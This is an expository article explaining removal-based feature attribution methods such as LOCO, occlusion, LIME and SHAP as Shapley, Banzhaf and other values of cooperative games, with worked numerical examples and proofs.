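# Removal-based feature attribution and its reading as Shapley, Banzhaf and other values of cooperative games

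## Scoring features by removal, and the cooperative games behind it

Removal-based feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model by removing parts of its input, measuring how its behaviour changes, and turning the changes into scores for those parts. Many of these scores are the same as quantities from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve together. Mathematicians and political scientists worked out those quantities decades earlier for other purposes, such as dividing the proceeds of a joint venture or measuring a voter's power.

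A trained model can be treated as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, ..., xd), called features, and returns a prediction. In a hospital, the features might be a patient's age, blood pressure and test results, and the prediction might be the probability of a disease. If f is a short linear formula, its coefficients show the role of each feature. Large neural networks and forests of decision trees are too complex to read this way, so researchers assign each feature a number, called an attribution, after the model is trained. A local explanation concerns one prediction (why did this patient get this diagnosis?), while a global explanation concerns the model over a whole dataset. The quantity being explained, called the behaviour here, can therefore be a single prediction, the error on that prediction, the average error over the data, or another quantity.

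Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 existing methods that work by removal, and sorted them by how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the measurements as scores. Most models need a complete input to produce an output, so these methods need a removal rule, such as replacing the missing feature with a fixed baseline value, drawing replacements from the data, or training a new model without the feature. The examples below need only a baseline of 0.

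### Removing one feature at a time

The obvious way to score a feature is to remove it, keep all the others, and record the change. Researchers in statistics and machine learning arrived at this leave-one-out score in several ways, without using game theory.

Leo Breiman's permutation importance, from 2001, shuffles one column of the dataset and measures how much worse the predictions get. The shuffling breaks the association between that feature and the outcome, as *High-Dimensional Inference Based on the Leave-One-Covariate-Out LASSO Path* (2020) points out in comparing it with a stricter alternative, which drops the feature altogether. Lei and colleagues named that alternative leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), and likened it to Breiman's measure. They refit the model without feature j and look at the increase in prediction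 error on new data. In the notation of *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), the LOCO score is an expected difference in loss, where loss is a measure of error:

LOCO score of j = E[loss of the model refitted without j − loss of the full model]

The idea of removal-based feature attribution is older than its name. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) credit the idea to Kohavi and John in 1997.

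In image recognition, occlusion amounts to leave-one-out with patches as the features. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a picture in fixed steps and measured the change in the network's activations at each position. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the result as a heat map in which the areas that matter most to the classification show the largest changes.

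Leave-one-out scores can badly understate the importance of redundant features. Let f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2), and let both inputs equal 5, so the prediction is 5. Setting either input to 0 leaves the prediction at 5, because the other input is still 5. Each feature therefore gets a leave-one-out score of 0, although setting both to 0 drops the prediction to 0. The same problem can occur with retraining. If two columns of a table hold the same measurement in different units, an ideal model refitted without one of them predicts just as well, so each column has a LOCO score of 0. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) argues more generally that LOCO can miss the high usefulness of a group of features because it evaluates them one at a time.

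The opposite error occurs when features have an effect only together. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, consider three features that yield 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of them reduces the output to 0, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to three times the output being explained.

One could instead add each feature to an empty input and call the resulting change its alone score. For the maximum, both alone scores are 5, which counts the same 5 twice. For the three features that need each other, all alone scores are 0. So removing features from the full input and adding them to an empty one can both mislead, and the missing information is in the model's outputs for the sets of features in between. Cooperative game theory has a standard way to represent the outputs for all these sets.

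### Cooperative games and their two origins

A cooperative game consists of a finite set N of players and a function v that assigns a number v(S), called the worth of S, to every subset S of N. The only restriction is that v(∅) = 0. A set of players is called a coalition, and N is the grand coalition. The definition involves no moves or strategies. A game with n players is a table of 2ⁿ numbers, one for each coalition.

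*Feature Attribution*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), gives the example of a parliament in which parties 1, 2 and 3 have three, two and one seats, and a bill needs four votes. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the bill and 0 if it cannot. The winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}.

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is the change in worth when i joins:

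v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

In the parliament, the party with two seats contributes 1 if it joins party 1 alone, and 0 if it joins any other coalition. The same is true of the party with one seat, so the two parties have the same effect on the outcome even though one has twice as many seats.

The study of voting power grew out of that gap between votes and power, and it produced two different ideas of what a player's number should mean. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the first scientific treatment to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist who wrote in 1946 with the new United Nations in view. Penrose assumed that everyone else votes at random and measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. This excess is half the probability that the voter's own vote decides the outcome. Hardly anyone took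 up the work, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of it in 1965, when US courts were arguing over "one person, one vote". Banzhaf measured a legislator's power by counting the voting combinations in which the legislator could change the outcome by switching sides.

Lloyd Shapley had started from a different problem, which was that a theory of rational play should be able to evaluate the prospect of having to play a game. In *A value for n-person games* (1953), he deduced from three axioms a unique number for each player. He later described this number, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Shapley and Martin Shubik applied it to voting in 1954.

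The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf measures both rest on marginal contributions, but they count different things. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, which Shapley wrote with Pradeep Dubey in 1979, explains that Banzhaf counts the ways in which a voter can swing the outcome, while Shapley and Shubik count the orders of support in which the voter is pivotal. Felsenthal and Machover think the two measures also capture different kinds of power. On their account, Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence over a decision, while Shapley and Shubik measured an expected share of a fixed prize, and the field confused the two for decades by treating influence as something that could be divided up. Naudot and colleagues call the Banzhaf index a generalisation of Shapley and Shubik's, but Banzhaf's 1965 article rejected the Shapley–Shubik index on the ground that legislators are not players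 out to maximise winnings. The distinction also matters for features, because a feature's influence on a prediction can differ from its share of that prediction.

### A model as a game

To turn a model into a game, let the features be the players. Fix an input x and a removal rule, and write f(x_S) for the model's output when only the features in S remain. Then set

v(S) = f(x_S) − f(x_∅)

Subtracting the output with all features removed makes the empty coalition worth 0, as the definition of a game requires. Acharya and de Raaij allow only non-negative worths, which suits games about money or votes. Feature attribution also requires negative worths, because a feature can lower a prediction.

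One example will serve throughout. The model is

f(x) = x1·x2·x3 + x4

at the point (2, 2, 3, 3.5), and removing a feature means setting it to 0. The full prediction is 2·2·3 + 3.5 = 15.5, and with every feature removed the output is 0, so no subtraction is necessary. The first three features work only as a team: take away any one of them and the product vanishes. Feature 4 adds its 3.5 regardless. The sixteen coalitions therefore have just four different worths.

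| Coalitions | Number of coalitions | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 15.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 12 |
| Feature 4 with at most two of features 1, 2 and 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| At most two of features 1, 2 and 3, without feature 4 | 7 | 0 |

The leave-one-out scores are 12, 12, 12 and 3.5, which total 39.5. The alone scores are 0, 0, 0 and 3.5. Both methods score feature 4 correctly, and their errors come only from the product of the other three features.

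### Dividends

A table of worths mixes together what a coalition produces as a whole and what its smaller parts would have produced anyway. The dividend d(S) separates them. It is the part of v(S) that no smaller subset of S accounts for. Economists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, and mathematicians the Möbius coefficient. One can compute it from the bottom up: start with d(∅) = 0, and for each larger coalition subtract from its worth the dividends of all its proper subsets. The inclusion–exclusion formula gives the same answer in one step:

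d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), with the sum over all subsets T of S

Here |S| is the number of players in S. The signs alternate with the size of T to correct for the double counting that simply subtracting the worths of smaller coalitions would cause. Conversely, the worth of a coalition is the sum of the dividends of all its subsets, so the dividends contain the same information as the worths.

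In the running example the single features come first. Their dividends equal their worths: 0 for features 1, 2 and 3, and 3.5 for feature 4. For two features the formula reads d({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}). The pair {1, 2} gives 0 − 0 − 0 = 0, and the pair {1, 4} gives 3.5 − 0 − 3.5 = 0; the other pairs follow one of these two patterns. Then comes the team:

d({1, 2, 3}) = v({1, 2, 3}) − v({1, 2}) − v({1, 3}) − v({2, 3}) + v({1}) + v({2}) + v({3}) = 12

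The remaining triples contain feature 4. For {1, 2, 4} the bottom-up rule leaves 3.5 − 3.5 = 0, because feature 4 already accounts for the whole worth, and the same goes for {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. For all four features it leaves 15.5 − 12 − 3.5 = 0. So the game has only two dividends that differ from zero, 12 for {1, 2, 3} and 3.5 for {4}, and they match the two terms of the model. (The match depends on the baseline of 0. A baseline of 1 for the first three features would leave part of the product standing after a removal, and the dividends would spread over smaller groups.)

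Dividends can also be negative. For max(x1, x2) with both inputs at 5, each feature has a dividend of 5, and the pair has 5 − 5 − 5 = −5. The pair's dividend is negative because the features are redundant, so the second adds nothing once the first is present. Gevaert and Saeys show that the marginal contribution of i to S is the sum of the dividends of {i} and of every group that i forms with members of S. When feature 1 joins feature 2, its own 5 and the pair's −5 cancel, which is why leave-one-out fails here.

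### Five axioms

A value is a rule that assigns one number to each player in any game. Many rules do this, and some are poor. Gevaert and Saeys test one that gives each player the average worth of the coalitions it belongs to. In a three-player game whose grand coalition is worth 8, the players get 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to almost twice the worth to be divided. Worse, player 1 gets 4.25 even though it adds exactly 1 to every coalition it joins. If every coalition containing player 2 becomes worth 3 more, player 1's score rises to 5.75, although it still adds exactly 1.

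To rule out such results, game theorists state axioms, which are conditions that a value should meet in every game. Five of them recur in the literature on attribution:

- **Linearity:** if a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's number is the same weighted sum of its numbers in those games.
- **Null player:** a player whose marginal contribution to every coalition is 0 gets 0.
- **Dummy player:** a player who adds the same amount, v({i}), to every coalition gets that amount.
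- **Symmetry:** two players who make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same number.
- **Efficiency:** the numbers of all players add up to v(N), the worth of the grand coalition.

The dummy axiom includes the null axiom as the case where the constant amount is 0, and authors often use "dummy" for both, which makes their lists of axioms hard to compare.

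In the running example, feature 4 is a dummy player, so the dummy axiom sets its score to 3.5. Features 1, 2 and 3 are symmetric even though x3 is 3 while x1 and x2 are 2, because symmetry depends on worths rather than input values, and removing any one of the three makes their product zero. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to 15.5. Leave-one-out scores satisfy the first four axioms in every game but fail the fifth, efficiency, and in this game their sum is off by 24.

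## Why every linear removal score is a value or interaction index of a game

Covert and colleagues sorted their 26 methods by three choices: a removal rule, a behaviour and a summary. Leave-one-out scores, alone scores and the rest come from different fields, but each follows from these choices. The removal rule gives an output for every set of known features. The behaviour turns each output into a number, such as the prediction itself or the negative of its error. The summary condenses the resulting table of 2ᵈ numbers, one for each set of features, into something a person can read.

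The three choices are independent, so a researcher can change one without changing the others. For example, occlusion and PredDiff differ only in how they replace a missing patch of an image. Occlusion uses a fixed value, while PredDiff samples a replacement that fits the surrounding pixels. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods by recombining the choices of existing ones. Such a catalogue shows which methods are similar, but proving that they are all game-theoretic requires exact definitions of the three choices.

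### Removal operators, behaviours and coefficients

Gevaert and Saeys treat removal as an operation on the whole model. A removal operator P_T takes the function f and returns another function, P_T(f), which is the model without the features in T. It has to meet two conditions:

- P_T(f) does not depend on the features in T.
- Removing nothing changes nothing: P_∅(f) = f.

Baseline, marginal and conditional removal all meet both conditions. The conditions are weak enough that even an impractical operator, such as one that returns 0 whenever any feature is missing, meets them.

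The behaviour map Φ turns a model into the quantity to be explained. For a single prediction, Φ leaves the model as it is. For average loss, Φ(f) is minus the average loss of f over the data, which is the same number at every input x. (The minus sign gives better models higher numbers.)

The summary consists of coefficients. Let A be the feature or group that receives the score, and T the set of removed features. For every pair of A and T there is a fixed number α(A, T), and

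score of A = Σ α(A, T) · Φ(P_T(f))(x), with the sum over all sets T of features

The leave-one-out score of feature i has coefficient 1 for T = ∅, −1 for T = {i}, and 0 for every other set. The alone score has coefficient 1 for the set of all features except i, −1 for the set of all features, and 0 for every other set.

Only this last step has to be linear. The model can be any function, and the behaviour can be a squared error or a variance. The score must be a weighted sum of the measured behaviours, with the same weights for every model and input.

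### The game behind a score

The coefficients belong to removed sets, whereas a coalition in a game is the set of features that stay. If S stays, the removed set is N∖S, the features of N outside S. Write u(S) for the behaviour measured with only S present, and a(A, S) for the coefficient that goes with it:

u(S) = Φ(P_{N∖S}(f))(x)

a(A, S) = α(A, N∖S)

The score of A is now the sum of a(A, S) · u(S) over all coalitions S. But u is not quite a game, because u(∅) is rarely 0. As before, subtracting u(∅) from every entry gives a game:

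v(S) = u(S) − u(∅)

Then replace each u(S) in the score by v(S) + u(∅):

score of A = Σ a(A, S) · v(S) + u(∅) · Σ a(A, S)

This is the representation theorem of Gevaert and Saeys. The first sum is a linear function of the worths, and every linear value of a cooperative game has that form. The rule is a value if it scores only single features and an interaction index if it also scores groups. A local method uses a new game at each input x, while a global method uses one game for the whole dataset.

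The remaining term is a constant shift, equal to the behaviour with everything removed times the sum of the coefficients. For leave-one-out and alone scores the coefficients are 1 and −1, so the shift is 0. The shift is not 0 for RISE, an image method that is one of the 26 methods Covert and colleagues include. RISE repeatedly removes each feature with probability one half and scores a feature by the mean output over the samples that kept it. In the running example, f(x) = x1·x2·x3 + x4 at (2, 2, 3, 3.5), this gives feature 1 a score of 4.75 and feature 4 a score of 5. Adding 10 to the model's formula raises these scores to 14.75 and 15, although no feature has gained any influence and every worth v(S) is unchanged.

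### Features that change nothing

The shift disappears if the method gives a score of 0 to every feature whose removal never changes the measured behaviour, whichever other features are missing. Gevaert and Saeys call such a feature locally independent, and they call a method that meets this requirement consistent at the level of features. In the game, a locally independent feature is a null player.

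Local independence depends on the input and the removal rule. Take max(x1, x2) with a baseline of 0. At (0, 2), feature 1 is already at its baseline, so removing it changes nothing. At (1, 2), removing feature 1 changes nothing while feature 2 is present, but lowers the output from 1 to 0 once feature 2 is removed. With a baseline of 3, feature 1 would matter even at (0, 2), because removing it would raise the output from 2 to 3. The requirement therefore makes scores consistent with the method's own measurements. It does not guarantee a score of 0 for every feature that the model's formula ignores, since under conditional removal such a feature can change the measurements through its correlation with others.

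Consistency forces the coefficients into pairs. Choose a coalition S without feature i, and imagine a table u that has a 1 at S, a 1 at S ∪ {i}, and 0 everywhere else. Feature i makes no difference anywhere in this table, so a consistent score must be 0. But only two entries of the table count, and the score is just a(i, S) + a(i, S ∪ {i}). The two coefficients must therefore cancel. The same argument works for every S, and grouping the terms in pairs gives

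score of i = Σ β(i, S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with the sum over all S without i

where β(i, S) = a(i, S ∪ {i}). The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The shift has gone, because the coefficients of each pair add up to 0. The converse is immediate: a null player has only marginal contributions of 0, so any weighted sum of them is 0 too.

In terms of the original coefficients, β(i, S) is α(i, T), where T is the complement of S ∪ {i}. The complement is easy to forget, but leave-one-out shows that it matters. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the marginal contribution of i to the set of all other features, so S ∪ {i} is the full set N and T is ∅. The weight is therefore α(i, ∅), which is 1. Omitting the complement would give α(i, N), which is 0.

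The proof assumes that some model can produce each of those test tables. No model can produce them if the operator returns 0 whenever any feature is missing. Gevaert and Saeys handle such cases by constructing substitute coefficients that come in pairs and give the same scores.

For groups, the corresponding requirement is that any group with a locally independent member scores 0. The pairing then applies to each member of the group in turn. For two features i and j it leaves a weighted sum of terms of the form

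v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

which is the amount by which the marginal contribution of i changes when j is present. In the running example this is 0 for features 1 and 2 on their own, since their product with a missing x3 is still 0, and 12 once feature 3 has joined. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs. Mathematicians call the result the discrete derivative of v, and at S = ∅ it is the dividend of the group.

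Averaging worths fails the test. In the three-player game from the discussion of axioms, it gave player 1 a score of 4.25 for always adding exactly 1. If player 1 instead adds nothing, its score is still 3.25, the mean of 0, 2, 4 and 7, all of which comes from the other two players. RISE computes this kind of average, so a pixel can get a high score because the rest of the picture is informative. Covert and colleagues point out that RISE comes close to the Banzhaf value, which is the mean worth of coalitions with the player minus the mean worth of coalitions without it. With this subtraction, player 1 gets 4.25 − 3.25 = 1 in the original game and 3.25 − 3.25 = 0 in the changed one.

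Consistency is sufficient but not necessary to remove the shift, since any coefficients that sum to 0 remove it. For example, in the version of image occlusion that Gevaert and Saeys analyse, a square patch slides over the picture, and a pixel's score is the average change in output over all the patches that contain it. If n patches contain the pixel, the coefficients are 1 for the intact picture and −1/n for each patch, which sum to 0, so there is no shift. But a pixel that has no effect of its own still gets a positive score if it always shares its patches with a pixel whose removal lowers the output. The method is consistent if each patch is a single pixel, or if the players are separate patches rather than pixels.

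Inconsistency is not always a defect. A score for the total effect of a group, such as the change in output when the whole group is removed, should not drop to 0 because one member is unused. In the running example, removing feature 4 together with an unused fifth feature lowers the output by 3.5. That number is a sensible measure of the effect of joint removal, though it does not measure an interaction between the two features.

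### Removal rules as decompositions of the model

Dividends split the worth of a coalition into parts that belong to its subsets. The same arithmetic works on whole functions, and it splits the model itself. For each set S of features, define a component

g_S = P_{N∖S}(f) − the sum of g_T over all T that are smaller subsets of S

In words: remove everything outside S, then subtract whatever the smaller subsets already account for. The one-step version has alternating signs, like the formula for dividends:

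g_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · P_{N∖T}(f), with the sum over all subsets T of S

Gevaert and Saeys call this the canonical additive decomposition. It is a functional decomposition, meaning that the components add up to f and each g_S depends only on the features in S. The components add up to f because the sum of g_T over all subsets T of S is P_{N∖S}(f), which for S = N is P_∅(f) = f. The second property follows by induction on the size of S, because g_S equals P_{N∖S}(f) minus the components g_T for all proper subsets T of S, and all these terms depend only on features in S.

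The name "canonical" is justified because there are no other functional decompositions. Start with any way of writing f as a sum of functions, one for each subset, such that the function for S uses only features in S. Then define removal of T as deleting every component that involves a feature in T:

P_T(f) = the sum of g_S over all sets S that contain no feature of T

The remaining function does not depend on T, and removing nothing leaves f unchanged, so this is a valid removal operator. Applying the formula for components to it recovers the original decomposition, so choosing a removal operator is equivalent to choosing a decomposition of the model.

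Several of these decompositions are older than the explanation methods that use them. Replacing removed features with uniform, independent draws yields the functional ANOVA decomposition, which Gevaert and Saeys trace to Wassily Hoeffding's 1948 work. Baseline removal yields the anchored decomposition, and marginal removal yields an average of anchored decompositions over baselines drawn from the data.

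The choice of rule matters a lot in the running example. With a baseline of 0, the components are the two terms of the formula, x1·x2·x3 and x4. If the baseline of the first three features is 1 instead, the product splits into a constant 1, three single terms such as (x1 − 1), three pair terms such as (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1), and the triple product (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1)(x3 − 1). At x = (2, 2, 3, 3.5), the single terms add up to 4, the pair terms add up to 5, and the triple product is 2. With the constant, the total is still 12, but the component for the group of three has dropped from 12 to 2.

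If the behaviour is the model's output, each component at x is a dividend of the game (apart from the constant g_∅, which the game subtracts). A marginal contribution is a sum of dividends, so every consistent score is a weighted sum of components:

score of i = Σ w(i, L) · g_{L ∪ {i}}(x), with the sum over all sets L of other features

The weight w(i, L) is the sum of β(i, S) over all coalitions S that contain L but not i. For leave-one-out, all the weight is on the largest such coalition, which contains every L. Each w(i, L) is therefore 1, and the score is the sum of all components that involve i. For the alone score, all the weight is on the empty coalition, so the score is just the component of feature i by itself. With the baseline of 1, feature 1 has a component of 1 by itself, 1 with feature 2, 2 with feature 3, and 2 with both. Its leave-one-out score is therefore 6 and its alone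 score is 1. Direct calculation gives the same scores, since setting x1 to 1 lowers the product from 12 to 6, and setting x1 to 2 with the other two features at 1 raises it from 1 to 2. The Shapley and Banzhaf values lie between these extremes and differ in how they weight interactions of each size.

Gevaert and Saeys apply this to models that consist mostly of effects of one or two features. They approximate those few components once, then compute scores for many inputs as weighted sums, which takes little computation.

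Components and dividends no longer correspond when the behaviour is not linear in the model. Let f = x1 + x2 with a baseline of 0, and let the behaviour be minus the squared error against an outcome y. The model has no interaction, so its component for the pair is 0. The game's dividend for the pair is −2·x1·x2, because squaring the error multiplies the two features together. The representation theorem still holds, but an interaction in the scores no longer implies an interaction in the model.

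### Occlusion, LOCO, permutation importance and LIME

Occlusion with one feature at a time and LOCO have the same coefficients, 1 and −1. Occlusion measures the output of a fixed model with one feature set to its baseline. LOCO measures average loss, and its removal operator deletes the columns in T and retrains, without using the model's internals. P_∅(f) = f therefore holds only if f is the model that the training procedure produces from all the columns. Gevaert and Saeys conclude that LOCO describes the learning algorithm, while occlusion describes one trained model. A redundant feature can thus have a LOCO score near 0 and still strongly affect the trained model's output.

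Permutation importance also uses the coefficients 1 and −1. Both frameworks list it as marginal removal with average loss, which is slightly inaccurate. Marginal removal averages the model's *output* over the replacement draws and then computes the loss, whereas shuffling a column computes the loss for each draw and then averages. Suppose that x1 is 1 or −1 equally often, that the outcome equals x1, and that the model predicts x1. After a shuffle, half the predictions are right and half are off by 2, so the mean squared error is 2. If the output is averaged first, every prediction is 0 and the error is 1. The two versions therefore give feature 1 scores of 2 and 1. Permutation importance still fits the game-theoretic reading, because the errors after shuffling each set of columns form a table u(S) and the score is a difference of two of its entries, but this table differs from the one that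 marginal removal gives.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, looks least like a value. It removes many different sets of features from one input, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, with one variable per feature that is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The fitted coefficients are the scores. Given a weight π(S) for each coalition, LIME without a penalty term chooses b0, b1, ..., bd to minimise

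Σ π(S) · (b0 + the sum of b_i over all i in S − u(S))²

A least-squares solution is a linear function of the numbers being fitted, which here are the entries u(S), so LIME's scores are linear removal scores. Adding a constant to all the outputs changes only the intercept b0, so it does not shift the scores.

The weights on the coalitions determine which score the fit returns. Covert and colleagues show that it returns leave-one-out scores if only the full set and the sets missing one feature have weight, and alone scores if only the empty set and the single features have weight. Equal weights for all coalitions give the Banzhaf value, and another choice gives the Shapley value. For max(x1, x2) with both inputs at 5, each feature has a leave-one-out score of 0, an alone score of 5, and Banzhaf and Shapley values of 2.5.

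Other weights can break consistency. Let the model be x1·x2 at the point (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of 0 and a third feature that the model does not use. If all eight feature sets have equal weight, the best linear fit gives scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the full set counts twice as much as each of the others, the scores become 13/24, 13/24 and 1/24. The third feature gets a nonzero score although it never changes the output, because a nonzero coefficient for it reduces the weighted error of the linear fit to x1·x2. A score can therefore be linear in the measurements without consisting of marginal contributions.

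Two details of LIME in practice limit the result further. First, LIME often adds an ℓ1 penalty, a term proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets small ones to exactly 0. Doubling all the model's outputs can then turn a score of 0 into a positive one, which no linear rule can do. Second, sources disagree about how LIME removes features. Gevaert and Saeys say that LIME for tabular data replaces them with baseline values, as occlusion does. According to Covert and colleagues, it draws a replacement that differs from the feature's present value, so the output "without" the feature still depends on that value. This would violate the first condition on removal operators. The outputs at any single input would still define a game, but the components g_S could depend on features outside S, and the decomposition would fail.

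*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists the choices of all 26 methods, and the table below gives a selection. Univariate predictors are models trained on one feature each. SHAP is the best-known method based on the Shapley value. SAGE and Shapley effects apply the same value to whole datasets.

| Method | Removal rule | Behaviour | Summary |
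|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Baseline | One prediction | Leave-one-out |
| PredDiff | Conditional | One prediction | Leave-one-out |
| Permutation importance | Marginal (by shuffling) | Average loss | Leave-one-out |
| Conditional permutation importance | Conditional | Average loss | Leave-one-out |
| LOCO | Retraining | Average loss | Leave-one-out |
| Univariate predictors | Retraining | Average loss | Alone score |
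| RISE | Baseline of 0 | One prediction | Mean output when kept |
| LIME for images | Baseline | One prediction | Weighted linear fit |
| LIME for tables | Draws that avoid the present value | One prediction | Weighted linear fit |
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal | One prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Conditional | Average loss | Shapley value |
| Shapley effects | Conditional | Variance of the output | Shapley value |

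Many of these methods differ from another method in a single column. For example, PredDiff and the conditional version of SHAP use the same kind of model output and differ only in how they summarise it.

### How much the theorem proves

Given its proof, the representation theorem seems less surprising than Gevaert and Saeys suggest. They call it surprising because it covers methods whose inventors weren't thinking about game theory. But the definition of a linear removal score already requires it to be a weighted sum of measured behaviours. A cooperative game is any table of numbers with a 0 for the empty set, and subtracting the empty set's entry from every entry produces that 0. The only other step is to label each entry by the set of features kept instead of the set removed.

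The theorem therefore gives little reason to choose any particular removal score. A rule that swapped the alone scores of features 1 and 2 would also be a linear value of a game. A "value" in this broad sense need not have the fairness that people associate with the Shapley value, because that fairness comes from axioms that a rule may or may not satisfy.

The consistency result has more content because it starts from a requirement that hardly anyone would reject and shows that a score must then take the form of marginal contributions for single features and discrete derivatives for groups. RISE fails this requirement and the Banzhaf value meets it, although the two methods look alike. The decomposition shows which parts of the model a score counts and how changing the removal rule moves the model's output from one part to another, neither of which can be read from the table of worths at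 one input.

### Scores outside the equivalence

Some popular explanations are not linear removal scores. Gevaert and Saeys give integrated gradients as an example. It moves in a straight line from a baseline to the input and adds up the model's slope with respect to each feature along the way. It therefore uses outputs at points where every feature is partly present, which no removal rule produces. For example, take the models x1·x2 and x1²·x2 at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of 0. Their tables are identical, with 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so any score based on baseline removal must treat the two models alike. Integrated gradients gives the features 1/2 and 1/2 for the first model, and 2/3 and 1/3 for the second.

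Other methods return a set of important features instead of numbers. One common version looks for the coalition with the largest u(S) − λ·|S|, where λ is a penalty per feature. Covert and colleagues connect this to game theory through excess, the amount by which a coalition's worth exceeds what its members receive. The method therefore involves a game, but its result is not a value and does not depend linearly on the game. In the running example with λ = 4.1, the best choice is the empty set, but if the model's output is doubled, the best choice is all four features. Gevaert and Saeys leave these methods to future work, though they expect that much of the theory of decompositions will carry over.

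LIME on images falls outside this result because it has no fixed set of players on which to define coefficients for all inputs. It divides each picture into segments and treats each segment as a feature, and the number and position of the segments change from one picture to the next. For one picture with one segmentation, the players are fixed, and the unpenalised fit is a value of the game among those segments.

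## The case for the Shapley value

A removal score that gives 0 to every feature without effect is a weighted sum of marginal contributions, but this requirement does not determine the weights. People who favour the Shapley value argue that fairness does. In their view, an explanation should divide the whole prediction among the features (efficiency), give equal scores to features that contribute equally (symmetry), and give nothing to a feature that adds nothing (null player). The Shapley value is the only value that satisfies these three axioms and linearity. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, see this foundation as what separates SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, from heuristic explanations.

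Efficiency probably has the most practical appeal. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a 30% risk of default and the average applicant a 10% risk. If the applicant asks why their risk is higher than average, Shapley values account for the whole difference because they sum to 20 percentage points, whereas leave-one-out scores need not.

### Averages over coalitions and over orderings

The Shapley value of player i in a game with n players is

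φ_i = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with the sum over all coalitions S without i

Here k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. The weight depends only on the size of S, and the weights of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1/n. With four players, i's contribution to the empty coalition has weight 1/4, its contribution to each of the three single players and three pairs has weight 1/12, and its contribution to the other three players together has weight 1/4.

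The same number comes out of a story about arrivals. Let the players enter a room one at a time, record what each adds on entering, and average over all n! orders of entry:

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], with the sum over all orderings, where P is the set of players before i

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows by counting that the formulas agree. The members of S can enter before i in |S|! orders, and the remaining players can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, so P equals S in |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! of the n! orderings.

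In the running example, f(x) = x1·x2·x3 + x4 at (2, 2, 3, 3.5) with a baseline of 0, feature 1 adds 12 if features 2 and 3 are already present and 0 otherwise. The coalitions that contain both are {2, 3}, with weight 1/12, and {2, 3, 4}, with weight 1/4, so feature 1's score is 12 · (1/12 + 1/4) = 4. The weights sum to 1/3 because feature 1 enters after features 2 and 3 in a third of the orderings. Features 2 and 3 also get 4, and feature 4 gets 3.5 because it adds 3.5 whenever it enters. The four scores sum to 15.5, the full prediction.

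The players' Shapley values sum to v(N) in every game. As players join in a given order, the coalition's worth goes from 0 to v(N), so their contributions add up to v(N). Averaging each player's contribution over all orderings preserves this sum.

### Why the axioms allow only one value

Gevaert and Saeys begin their uniqueness proof with unanimity games. For a non-empty set R of players, the unanimity game u_R assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of R and 0 to every other coalition. The product in the running example is 12 times the unanimity game of {1, 2, 3}.

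The axioms determine every player's value in such a game. Players outside R never change the worth, so they get 0. Any two members of R are symmetric, because a coalition that lacks both is still worth 0 after either one joins, so all members get the same value. Efficiency requires these values to sum to 1, so each member of R gets 1/|R|.

Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are its dividends. This restates the fact that the worth of a coalition is the sum of the dividends of its subsets. Linearity then extends the result from unanimity games to all games:

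φ_i = Σ d(R)/|R|, with the sum over all sets R that contain i

Any value that meets the four axioms must equal this one. The average over orderings meets them because it is linear in the worths, a null player adds 0 in every ordering, the players' values add up to the required total, and swapping two symmetric players in every ordering leaves the average unchanged. So the average over orderings equals the sum over dividends. The dividend formula is often the quickest to use, and here it gives 12/3 = 4 and 3.5/1 = 3.5. It also shows that the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the features involved.

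The axioms single out the Shapley value even if a rule for explaining one model does not have to respect sums of unrelated games. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that, to fix the value of a game v, it is enough to apply the axioms to sums and differences of the subgames of v. In a subgame, only the players of some set S count. In feature attribution, this means using the same model and input with all features outside S permanently removed. These games suffice because d(R)·u_R, the building block of the proof, is an alternating sum of the subgames for the subsets of R.

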